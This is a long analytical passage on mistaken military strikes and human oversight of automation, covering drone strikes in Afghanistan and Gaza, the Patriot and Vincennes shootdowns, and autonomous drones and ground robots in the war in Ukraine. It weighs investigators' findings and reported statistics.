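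According to the newspaper's account of McHale's report, the crew led the commander to believe that the vehicles held only armed insurgents. In the transcript, however, the pilot mentioned possible children to the controller at least twice. He left out how confident the analysts were about the children and that they doubted the flanking theory. A rule requiring crews to report children would therefore not have been enough, because this crew reported them in a weakened form.

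McHale found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement, though he thought the strike went against the intent of McChrystal's orders to limit civilian harm. Holder's deeper objection is that the crew and the controller treated the rules as a list of conditions to satisfy for an attack they already wanted, and so never asked who the passengers were. He also points out that McHale criticised the pilot for weakening the reports of children but praised the controller as "the most mature voice on the radio", even though it was the controller who argued that children could be fighters.

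Holder is persuasive about the people in the cockpit transcript, but the transcript records only what the drone crew said and heard. The interviews on Geographical Imaginations show that the lawyer at Kandahar applied the same rules and concluded that the grounds for a strike were insufficient. The rules allowed the mistake, but someone with a wider view who was less committed to the attack could use them to argue against it.

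### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, the US military was looking for a white Toyota Corolla that it expected Islamic State to use in another attack. Drone crews followed one for eight hours. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. He made several stops, and he and his colleagues loaded containers of water into the car. The people watching thought the containers held explosives. A missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children, in the courtyard of his home.

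Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, blamed "confirmation bias and communications breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The Intercept (2021) reported that Said found no violation of the law of war and recommended no criminal discipline.

Eight hours of watching may make such a mistake more likely because modest misjudgments multiply as surveillance continues. In an example with invented numbers, analysts start with a 10% probability (odds of 1 to 9) that they are following the right car. They then see five ordinary things, such as a stop at a building or men loading containers. If each is only 1.2 times as likely for a bomber as for an innocent driver, the odds become 1.2⁵/9, and the probability rises to 22%. If the analysts treat each as three times as likely for a bomber, the odds become 3⁵/9,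 or 27 to 1, and the probability rises to 96%.

Said told reporters that the video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, but that a viewer would have had to be looking for the child to notice. He recommended that someone on the strike team have the job of challenging the others' assumptions, and that people watching from different places share more information.

The Intercept was not satisfied, and described the evidence behind such strikes as "often razor thin". It noted that Said released only a one-page summary and none of the specific intelligence. His diagnosis of "confirmation bias" depends on how strong that intelligence was. If it pointed strongly to a white Corolla at one of Ahmadi's stops, the first step was reasonable and the error came later. If it was vague, the strike was unsound from the start, and "confirmation bias" understates the failure.

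### The World Central Kitchen convoy, April 2024

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones attacked three World Central Kitchen cars in central Gaza, killing seven aid workers. The aid organisation had agreed the convoy's movements with the Israeli military.

The Israeli military published its findings four days later. Its forces had seen one gunman, then a second, on an aid truck that the cars were escorting. The trucks went to a warehouse to unload. When the cars drove away, a commander wrongly assumed that the gunmen were inside and belonged to Hamas. According to the Associated Press's account of the briefing, a colonel authorised the strikes after a major, watching grainy drone video, thought that someone in the convoy was armed. The cars had the organisation's logo on their roofs, but the drone's camera could not pick it up at night, and the officers did not know about the agreed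 plan. The drones hit the cars one after another over about four minutes, continuing even after some people from the first car had moved to the second.

In this case, unlike the other two, the military found that its forces had seriously violated their own procedures. It dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders.

Australia, which had a citizen among the dead, sent Mark Binskin, a former chief of its defence force, to examine the Israeli response. His August 2024 report broadly supported the Israeli account, concluding that the military had not knowingly or deliberately attacked the organisation and that its controls had failed. He added that confusion about the convoy's movements had probably made things worse, and that the organisation's locally hired armed guards had made it look as if Hamas was present. The guards help explain the first suspicion, but not why a commander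 concluded that the gunmen were in the cars without having seen them get in.

World Central Kitchen said the Israeli military could not credibly investigate its own failure, and asked for an independent commission. Binskin's review only partly meets that demand. He was an outsider and had Israeli cooperation, but he was assessing the military's own investigation.

### Separating the causes

| Possible cause | Uruzgan | Kabul | World Central Kitchen |
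|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Plausible for the ground commander, doubtful for the drone crew | Fear of a second bombing, but eight hours to watch | Little time between strikes |
| Expectation | Radio calls suggested an attack, so any vehicle looked hostile | A warning about a white Corolla | A gunman on a truck suggested gunmen in the cars |
| Lost information | Analysts' and lawyer's doubts never reached the commander | Observers in different places did not share what they knew | The agreed plan did not reach the officers |
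| Rules | A broad definition of "imminent" | No violation found | Forces broke their own procedures |

Overload is the weakest explanation for the three misidentifications. The Predator crew had more than three hours to assess the convoy, and spent part of that time speculating about where the passengers might have hidden a mortar. The ground commander is more likely to have been overloaded, because he was directing searches while judging a convoy he couldn't see.

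Expectation played a part in all three cases. People formed the first suspicion themselves and passed it to others, who then interpreted the video in light of it. No investigator reported that software had recommended the target, so none of these cases shows automation bias of the kind the experiments measured.

Bad expectations have also misled soldiers who could see their targets directly, but remote operation adds another risk. Live video lets many people watch at once, and each may assume that someone else has checked. In Uruzgan, the analysts had the independent opinion that makes a human check worthwhile, but they had to send it through the crew they disagreed with. The pilot also treated the analysts as a source of agreement. After they reported another weapon, he said he would make his radio call and then look over to find that they had said the same thing. A direct line to the ground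 controller would have let the analysts bypass the crew, but it would also have added another voice to a busy radio.

### A control station that cut the engine

Some errors start with the equipment. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, while patrolling the Mexican border. Nobody was hurt.

The control station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator, and either could fly the aircraft. The lever that controlled the engine's fuel supply on the pilot's console adjusted the camera's iris on the other. When the pilot's console froze, he transferred control to the second one. A checklist required him to match the positions of the levers first, but he didn't. The second console's lever was in a position that had been harmless for the camera but now shut off the fuel, and the engine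 stopped.

The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but did not realise why. He deliberately cut the data link, which was supposed to make the aircraft climb and fly a safe route by itself, but it could not climb without engine power.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the control station. It listed repeated console failures, poor maintenance by the manufacturer and weak oversight by the border agency as contributing factors. This ranking is debatable, since a pilot can forget a checklist at any time, and doing so stopped the engine here only because the designers had given one lever two functions.

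Lynch, Banks and colleagues, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, also treat human error as the start of an inquiry rather than its conclusion. They reconstruct the crash of a British Watchkeeper drone during a training flight in Wales in 2018. Five people, including an instructor, were in its control station, so having more people present is not a reliable safeguard. Lynch and colleagues emphasise clearly defined roles, training and display design.

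### When the machine is wrong and when it is right

Patriot and Aegis are crewed air-defence systems, used on land and on ships, not unmanned vehicles. This section includes them because investigators have documented unusually well how their crews supervised automation that could kill.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where hardly anything else was flying. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where objects are much easier to misidentify. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, says that Patriot's success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, which others dispute, left the Army too confident in the automatic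 mode.

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes on radars. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, that the system's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, and that the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed.

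Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. In early April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers "to ready", intending only to prepare them for firing. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor used its own seeker to home in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

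The second arrangement formally put a human in the loop, since no launcher could fire without an order. But the officer didn't know, or had forgotten, that his order amounted to approval. This kind of check works only if the person understands which action releases the weapon.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair, as the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He describes short courses that taught procedures by rote and a command climate that encouraged trust in the system. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control.

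Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned about the automatic mode in 1992 and says an investigator told him his old paper had predicted everything. But some of his evidence doesn't depend on whether that warning was right. He reports that operational tests before the war had produced some of the same kinds of incident, and that they still occurred in tests after the Army changed its training, especially when events didn't follow the test script.

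On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported a military code and said the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The captain believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter.

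The Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people distort information to fit the event they expect. The crew therefore overrode correct information. Some of them seem to have misread it, and distrust of the machine was probably not the reason. The display was easy to misread, since operators had to compare successive altitude figures to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The system had also changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a distant US aircraft that was descending, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the wrong aircraft.

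Telling crews to trust their system less might have saved the F/A-18, because the Patriot crews needed a reason to doubt a firm classification. It would not have helped the airliner, because the system on the *Vincennes* already had the correct information and the crew needed to see it more clearly.

### What the mishap statistics count

Researchers have classified whole sets of accident reports to find out how common each kind of failure is. Most of these accidents are crashes, and the studies don't cover mistaken strikes.

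*The Role of Human Causal Factors in U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents* (Manning, Rash and colleagues, 2004) classifies 56 Army accidents. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), written for the American aviation regulator, compares aircraft types across the services. *Human Factors in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable, 2006) covers ten years of military mishaps. Lynch and colleagues cite a later study by Oncu and Yildiz.

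| Study | Accidents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manning and colleagues | 56, US Army | Human error in 32% |
| Williams | US Army, Navy and Air Force | Human factors in 21% to 68%, depending on the aircraft |
| Tvaryanas and colleagues | 221, US military | Human factors in 60% |
| Oncu and Yildiz | 68, US military, 2011–2014 | Unsafe acts made up 38% of causal factors |

Unlike the earlier figures, the 38% is a share of causal factors rather than accidents, and an accident can have several causal factors. Oncu and Yildiz attributed 53% of the unsafe acts to errors of judgment and decision, or about 20% of all causal factors.

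The other figures vary partly because the aircraft differ. Williams found that mechanical and electrical failures caused more accidents than human error on most types of aircraft, and that each type had its own kinds of human error. He thought anyone who studied the controls and procedures could have foreseen many of the accidents.

The share of crashes caused by human error can rise without crews getting worse, because other causes become less common. Suppose a fleet has 50 crashes, 10 from human error and 40 from mechanical failure, so the human share is 20%. If engineers prevent 30 of the mechanical failures, human error still causes 10 crashes, but the total falls to 20 and the human share rises to 50%.

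The categories also depend on how far back investigators look. Manning's and Tvaryanas's teams used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which has four levels: unsafe acts by operators, the conditions that led to them, supervision, and the organisation's decisions. The Nogales crash had causes at all four levels. The pilot skipped a checklist, his console had frozen and the other console was confusingly designed, his instructor was elsewhere, and the agency had not dealt with earlier console failures. A study that records only the last human action would count the crash as pilot error.

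### Hindsight and the missing cases

Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable once people know it. A reader who knows that the passengers in Uruzgan were civilians can hardly avoid seeing the dawn prayer as innocent, and may judge the crew by information the crew did not have. Hawley accuses the Patriot board of this bias because it decided afterwards that the officer had enough evidence to abort the missile. He also says that specialists can predict the kinds of error a system will produce far better than their timing or frequency.

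What witnesses tell investigators can differ from the record made at the time. The gunship's commander told McHale that he had not considered the vehicles an obvious direct threat, but Geographical Imaginations notes that the communications transcript shows no such reluctance.

Records made before the outcome are the best protection against hindsight bias. The lead analyst sent her messages about flanking more than 90 minutes before the strike, so nobody can dismiss her doubts as hindsight. But the analysts also wrongly reported that the passengers had weapons.

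The other problem is the lack of files on correct strikes and near misses to compare with the mistakes. If crews described vehicles as "flanking" in 80% of mistaken strikes and also in 80% of correct ones, the word wouldn't help to tell them apart. Holder concedes he can't say whether the behaviour he describes is common, and asks governments to publish transcripts of operations that apparently went without problems.

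Militaries do collect some reports of near misses. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot in 1991. The US Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010) invited contributions to a page on incidents and "near-incidents", but the page was on a classified network.

Crews draw their own lessons from the strikes they remember. While the Predator crew looked for weapons and found none, the sensor operator recalled an attack a few weeks earlier. A crew had watched a group for hours without seeing a rifle, but photographs of the bodies showed plenty of weapons. The memory gave him some reason to think that the convoy might have unseen weapons if such cases were common, but if this one was unusual, it made an unarmed convoy look more dangerous than it was. McHale investigated only one strike, so he could not determine how common such cases were.

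## Aerial drones with automated functions in the war in Ukraine

By the end of 2025, Ukrainian officials credited drones with more than 80% of all enemy targets destroyed, according to The Cipher Brief. Nobody can investigate each of so many attacks the way McHale investigated the one in Uruzgan. Outsiders learn about the software on these drones mainly from interviews, wreckage, and claims by the armies and companies involved.

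### Why armies moved functions to software

Jamming is one reason to automate drones. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres. Near these jammers, a pilot flying by hand can lose control of the drone on its final approach, when steering matters most. Larger jammers cover much wider areas. Hills and buildings also block the pilot's signal, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian pilots.

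Skilled pilots are also scarce. Front-line operators told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeed only 10% to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30% to 50%. The paper mentions signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a truck moving at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres. Manual flying takes many hours to learn, but a recruit can learn the automated functions in half an hour to a day. This shorter training matters to an army whose front-line units have only 50% to 60% of the soldiers they should have, according to The Cipher Brief.

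Pilots are also targets. Since 2024, an elite Russian drone unit called Rubicon has attacked Ukrainian forces well behind the front. One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, and another lost most of its vehicles, launch sites and antennas. The Cipher Brief doesn't name the brigades or say how many people the 70% represents.

Software that finishes an attack after the link fails will overcome jamming near the target, but the pilot still has to be close enough to fly the drone there. Moving the pilot to another city protects her but makes her depend on a longer link. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until 2026, wanted operators to be able to control drones from anywhere in the country before the drones became fully autonomous.

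### Navigation

When jamming blocks satellite navigation, a drone can find its way by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Ukrainian long-range drones do this on flights deep into Russia, along routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints.

People still make nearly all the decisions about the target, and make them before take-off. An operator of one such drone, the Lyutyi, usually receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages from analysts he doesn't know, which describes the target and the flight minute by minute. CSIS reports that the final approach is mainly manual.

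In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, Irina Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, says that her company uses image comparison to make a last correction to the aim, and that a human should make the final decision. Another expert in the article warns that a drone sent 200 km on its own could develop a fault on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Such a fault is more dangerous if the drone picks its own target, because the software will look for trucks or tanks in a place nobody meant to search.

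### Target recognition

Target-recognition software once worked from about 300 metres away. By 2025, its range averaged 1 km in combat and reached 2 km in the best conditions, according to CSIS. One user quoted in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, no operator needed"), an October 2026 Radio Svoboda report by Мартищенко, calls this "super" because the AI can detect a target a kilometre away and put a box around it when the pilot might not see it at all.

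This helps a tired pilot with a poor picture. But if she can't make out the object, she can't check the label until she flies closer.

The Ukrainian company ZIR sells a recognition module about the size of a bar of soap. The company says the software recognises targets including infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, and guides the drone to within roughly 90 cm. That figure measures how accurately the drone hits, not how often the software mistakes a minivan for a military truck. CSIS gives no error rate for any visual recognition system. The only false-alarm rate in its paper is 1.6%, for Zvook, a network of microphones that detects incoming drones and missiles by sound.

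CSIS is also inconsistent about decoys. Its summary presents the software as an answer to decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but the paper later lists them among the software's most pressing problems. CSIS also acknowledges that recognition works less well in real combat than in controlled conditions. Both armies use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, so developers have to keep retraining their models.

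### Terminal guidance and its hit rates

Manufacturers described the VGI-9 to CSIS as one of the most widely used terminal-guidance systems. The pilot chooses the target and when to lock on, and can make small corrections afterwards if the link still works. If the link is lost, the pilot can no longer intervene. At 100 km/h, a drone that locks on from 1 km away flies for another 36 seconds, long enough for a bus to pull up beside the target.

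Writing in Salon, Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame describes a November 2025 attack that a Ukrainian drone completed by itself. The pilot had selected a probable Russian tank before jamming or some other disruption broke the link to the drone.

Bondar of CSIS reports that software of this kind raises the success rate of attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. She relies on several interviewees from different military organisations and companies who agreed on the figures, not on a count of attacks. Some of those companies may sell such systems, and people who work in the same small field may have heard the same number. The Breaking Defense headline *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) nevertheless presents the gain as a fact.

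The paper's other figures may come from the same estimates, so they may not be independent confirmation. If 12% of drones succeed, a unit needs about eight for each success (1/0.12), and at 75% it needs 1.3. This matches Bondar's statement that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Her claim that strikes become "three to four times" more likely to succeed fits only the top of the old range, since a unit that started at 10% would have improved seven- or eightfold.

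It is also unclear what counts as an attempt. For example, if a unit launches 100 drones, loses 60 on the way, locks on with the other 40 and hits with 30, its success rate is 30% of launches but 75% of locks. If the old figure counts launches and the new one counts locks, much of the improvement comes from the change in counting.

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Commanders may also have given them to their best pilots, or saved them for tanks and artillery, against which CSIS finds the VGI-9 most effective. Some gain is still very plausible, because lost links cause many misses and the software solves that problem.

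If a pilot mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle and the drone flies into it, the attack counts as a hit, so even a perfect hit rate could include attacks on the wrong objects. The table uses an assumed rate of one wrong choice of object in ten attacks.

| | By hand, 15% hit | Terminal guidance, 75% hit, same number of attacks | Terminal guidance, same number of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 100 | 20 |
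| Hits | 15 | 75 | 15 |
| Right objects hit | 13.5 | 67.5 | 13.5 |
| Wrong objects hit | 1.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

If the unit launches as many drones as before, it hits five times as many wrong objects. If it stops after the same number of hits, it hits no more wrong objects than before, and fewer stray drones come down near bystanders. Terminal guidance could also change how well pilots choose targets. They may choose worse if they have to lock on early, when the target looks smaller on the screen, or better if not having to steer gives them more time to look. CSIS has no figures on this.

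It can be hard to tell from the outside whether software was steering a drone. Bondar's follow-up for CSIS, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026), examines the Russian Lancet attack drone. Its manufacturer, ZALA Aero, claims hits on fast Ukrainian naval drones, and a Lancet operator said in an interview that an AI feature "takes over and does the job" on the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought the flight path looked as if a person was steering.

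### Interceptors that need no approval for each shot

Ukrainian designers built the Octopus interceptor to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each attack. People set its rules in advance and supervise it. The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass attack, waiting for approval could kill more soldiers and civilians than letting the system fire.

For example, if 100 drones arrive over ten minutes in a hypothetical attack, one comes every six seconds. An operator who needs 15 seconds for each approval can deal with 40 of them, and the other 60 get through.

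A mistake may also do less harm here than in an attack on the ground, since the usual target has nobody aboard. But Ukrainian drones and crewed aircraft also fly over Ukraine, and in 2003 Patriot batteries that were also defending against fast attacks shot down two friendly aircraft. The Cipher Brief describes how the Octopus is meant to work, but does not report how many drones it has shot down or how many of them were friendly.

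It is also unclear how the Octopus fits Ukraine's policy. According to McAuliffe in Salon, defence ministry rules require people to verify targets in the "final stages of interception". If the Octopus works as described, either the rules exempt it or the ministry treats general supervision as verification.

### One operator and several drones

Dmytro Sofyna, head of the Ukrainian technology company Winstars.AI, says in РБК-Україна's *Рої дронів та "розумна" навігація* that people are gradually moving from flying one drone by hand to giving a task to a group of drones, with algorithms dividing the roles and routes. This would let one operator control more drones, choosing their task instead of each movement.

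There is little evidence that armies use drone swarms in combat. In 2025 CSIS found that Ukrainian forces had run only small experiments with them. The Russian company Kronshtadt had been promoting swarms since 2021, including one of up to ten small drones controlled by a larger aircraft. Bondar found no public evidence that anyone had used Kronshtadt's swarms, and members of the Ukrainian military had not seen them. Russia readily uses half-finished systems in combat, so she argues that the absence of these swarms means they probably never got beyond the concept stage. In October 2026, Al Bayan's *جندي لا ينام.. هل يغيّر الذكاء الاصطناعي شكل الحروب؟* reported that the British government was giving British defence firms access to Ukrainian battlefield data to help them develop AI for swarms, which suggests that much work remains.

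The Institute for the Study of War (2025) uses "swarm" to mean a group of drones that work together and share out tasks with the help of AI. Six drones could follow the same stored route a minute apart without responding to one another, and they would not be a swarm in this sense. The best evidence of swarming in combat concerns the V2U, a Russian attack drone that reportedly uses visual markings on the aircraft to coordinate in groups. If these reports are right, no operator directs the group, unlike when one person controls several drones.

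### Who reviews 12,000 detections a week

Avengers, the Ukrainian decision-support system, analyses drone and camera video. Its reported maximum of 12,000 detections a week averages about one every 50 seconds, day and night. The table shows how many people it would take to check every detection if each worked 40 hours a week.

| Time per detection | Hours of review a week | Full-time reviewers | Average number on duty at once |
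|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 40 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 minute | 200 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 minutes | 2,000 | 50 | 12 |

A single reviewer could check the whole list by spending 12 seconds on each detection. That might be enough time to confirm a tank in an open field, but not to find out who is in a van.

In 2025 CSIS reported that people still did most of the classifying and logging of what appeared in live drone video, and that several could watch the same stream. Software ranked the streams so that people saw the busiest ones first. Because automated analysis uses a lot of computing power, the ministry's team reserved a later, more thorough version of this analysis for helping reviewers with the most difficult footage, such as blurred or high-altitude images. Neither CSIS nor The Cipher Brief gives the number of reviewers or the time they take.

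The figure of 12,000 also overstates the number of decisions to attack. Three drones may film the same tank on the same day, and Ukraine doesn't have the munitions to attack everything it finds. If one detection in 20 (an invented figure) led to a serious proposal to attack, there would be 600 proposals a week. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 100 hours, or the work of two and a half full-time reviewers.

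The Cipher Brief raises the concern that exhausted analysts will "rubber-stamp" labels they can't properly re-evaluate. Ukrainian officials reply that Avengers filters information for people, who still validate the targets. Sofyna goes further, claiming that AI alerts will keep operators from missing critical changes because of fatigue. That can be true only of changes the software detects. Records of how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected the label would show whether people are actually checking the labels.

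### The V2U and the dispute over full autonomy

In March 2025, CSIS reported that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine. Bondar likewise told Nover that nobody had yet deployed "killer robots" there (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*).

Ukraine's military intelligence agency said Russia had been using the V2U since that February. In mid-May, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who had inspected recovered V2Us, said Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day, as reported in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). He thought the flights were also helping to train the drone's AI.

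By April 2026, Bondar had changed her assessment. CSIS's second report concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", referring to the V2U. Ukrainian analysts had found a computer in the drone powerful enough to run recognition software, but none of the communications equipment an operator would need to control it. Observers also reported that V2Us picked targets independently. McAuliffe likewise writes in Salon that the V2U is configured to select and attack targets without an operator, and dates the wrecks without external communications to late 2025.

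The missing equipment is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but the drone could have been flying to coordinates entered before launch. The computer shows only what the drone was capable of. The drone's behaviour is the most direct evidence, but also the hardest to observe. If a V2U left its route to chase a truck that had arrived after take-off, that would be difficult to explain unless the drone had selected the target itself.

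Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. The 2025 paper defined autonomy as achieving goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable environments. US Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does, as one that selects and attacks targets by itself. A crude drone that attacks the first truck-shaped object it detects could meet the directive's definition but not the paper's. Another reason is that Bondar's first study focused on Ukraine's systems, while the V2U is Russian.

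Ukraine claims to have used such weapons too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Fedorov told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. He also said Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. If the 2024 claim is true, CSIS's first finding was wrong about Ukraine as well. But McAuliffe notes reports that operators had preprogrammed the quadcopters, so the drones may not have chosen their own targets. Fedorov is also an advocate for such weapons, campaigning for a "robot army" and arguing that Ukraine must acquire the technology first and help write the rules later.

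### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. The main source for this account is a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and by many other outlets. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

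By this account, operators sent the drone, a cheap fixed-wing Molniya, towards a particular petrol station. Onboard software then chose the aim point, most likely propane tanks. The drone failed to clear a block of flats on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It was flying in a group of about six that gave off no radio signals.

The first clues that the software chose the target were missing antennas and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer that costs a few hundred dollars, but neither proves it. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without antennas could be following a programmed route. The Vector, a German reconnaissance drone whose manufacturer emphasises keeping human operators in the loop, uses the same type of computer. Investigators found stronger evidence in the unencrypted code, which contained images of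 the terrain and the kinds of object the drone would attack.

Reporters saw two unexploded drones from earlier attacks, and Nvidia confirmed that the computer in the newspaper's photographs was its product. But the interpretation of the code comes from the Ukrainian side, and Bondar said the strike would be the first documented case of its kind only if the findings hold up. Her April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U. Both statements can be true if those casualties were injuries or undocumented deaths.

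News outlets described the drone's independence differently. Ruberry's (2026) headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, implies that people had no role in the attack, whereas McAuliffe calls the drone's autonomous targeting "less comprehensive" than the V2U's. Under the ICRC's definition, whether the drone was an autonomous weapon depends on what people chose as the target. If they chose the petrol station and the software only picked the spot to hit, the system was close to ordinary terminal guidance. If they chose an area and the software picked an object in it, the drone was an autonomous weapon. The code supports the second reading because it looks for certain kinds of object, so the drone might have attacked a different one if it had been there.

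The drone never reached its aim point, so the choice of that point may not have caused the deaths. A pilot watching live video might have avoided the flats, or might have lost the signal behind them. In either case, people decided to send an explosive drone to a petrol station next to homes.

### Forecasts and the position in October 2026

On 23 September 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that AI could begin taking decisions in the war the following year, according to РБК-Україна's *Зеленський*. He said this while arguing that the war must end before then. Reports of his wording differ. According to РБК-Украина's *Год до войны без людей?*, he said there was a real chance that AI as well as people would take decisions on the battlefield. Kakissis's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports him saying that AI could "lead" those decisions. If the account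 of the Zaporizhzhia strike is right, AI has arguably begun taking battlefield decisions already, but leading them would be a much larger change.

A trade council of Ukrainian arms makers told РБК-Украина that the trend he described is already under way, but that in most combat systems a commander or operator still makes the final decision to fire. Ukraine's forces reportedly use more than 70 types of system with AI or machine vision to attack targets. McAuliffe found no reliable estimate of how many such drones are in use, but she puts them at a small percentage of the millions that both sides have deployed.

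In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview published on 7 October, a Ukrainian specialist said it was probably too early to speak of mass use of AI in Russian weapons, though he admitted he did not have the full picture. Ukrainians learn of a new Russian device every two or three weeks, when they bring one down intact or find one that failed to explode. He expects Russia to expand production very quickly once it has a design that works reliably.

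## Ground robots in combat

Software on some aerial drones can finish an attack after the pilot has chosen the target. Ground robots have less of this help, and their operators usually steer them the whole way. An aerial drone meets few obstacles once it is above the trees, but a ground robot has to get past every ditch, crater and fallen branch on its route. In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), a Ukrainian official says these obstacles make missions with ground robots much harder to plan and carry out. He adds that it is a misconception that any drone pilot can simply sit down and operate one.

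### Driving through a camera

Most ground robots have wheels or tracks because these are simple and cheap, but RAND points out that soldiers on foot can climb, jump and wade through places these robots can't cross. Software that could drive a robot over such ground by itself would need a lot of computing power. Putting the computer on the robot makes the robot more expensive, while putting it elsewhere makes the robot depend on a radio link. Near the ground, even a low rise can block the signal. A robot that loses contact can at least stop without crashing, but it is then an easy target.

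The camera also limits what the operator can see. It usually sits low, so tall grass can hide a trench, and its narrow view leaves out whatever is beside the tracks. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle* (Musicant, Botzer and Richmond-Hacham, 2024), 148 people drove a simulated car through a city with the camera either at a driver's eye level or on the roof. With the roof camera, they finished most tasks faster and reported less frustration and mental demand, but they crashed just as often. A camera on a mast would probably help a robot's operator too, but it would make the robot easier to spot, and RAND counts a low profile among ground robots' advantages.

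Remote drivers also lack the physical sensations of being in the vehicle. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) recommends testing whether remote drivers know the slope of the road and the vehicle's speed, which drivers inside a car sense through their bodies. An operator who misjudges a slope may tip the robot over. Better displays may not solve this. *Steer with Me* (2020) describes an earlier comparison of headsets and ordinary screens, in which remote drivers hit obstacles in tight spaces whichever display they used.

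Delay makes all of this worse, because the operator sees where the robot was a moment ago and her correction also arrives late. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) treats 150 milliseconds as a moderate delay, typical of mobile phone networks. At 10 km/h, a robot travels about 40 cm in that time and nearly three metres in a full second, which is enough to put it in a ditch.

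A changing delay is harder to handle than a constant one, presumably because a driver can learn to steer early when the delay is constant. The review *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that long and variable delays make effective remote driving nearly impossible. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), a simulation of camera-based lane keeping, reports that performance doesn't decline in proportion to delay, so engineers can't scale up a result from a short delay to a long one. *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) suggests a predictive display that shows where the vehicle probably is now. This helps with steering but can't show a crater that the camera hasn't captured yet.

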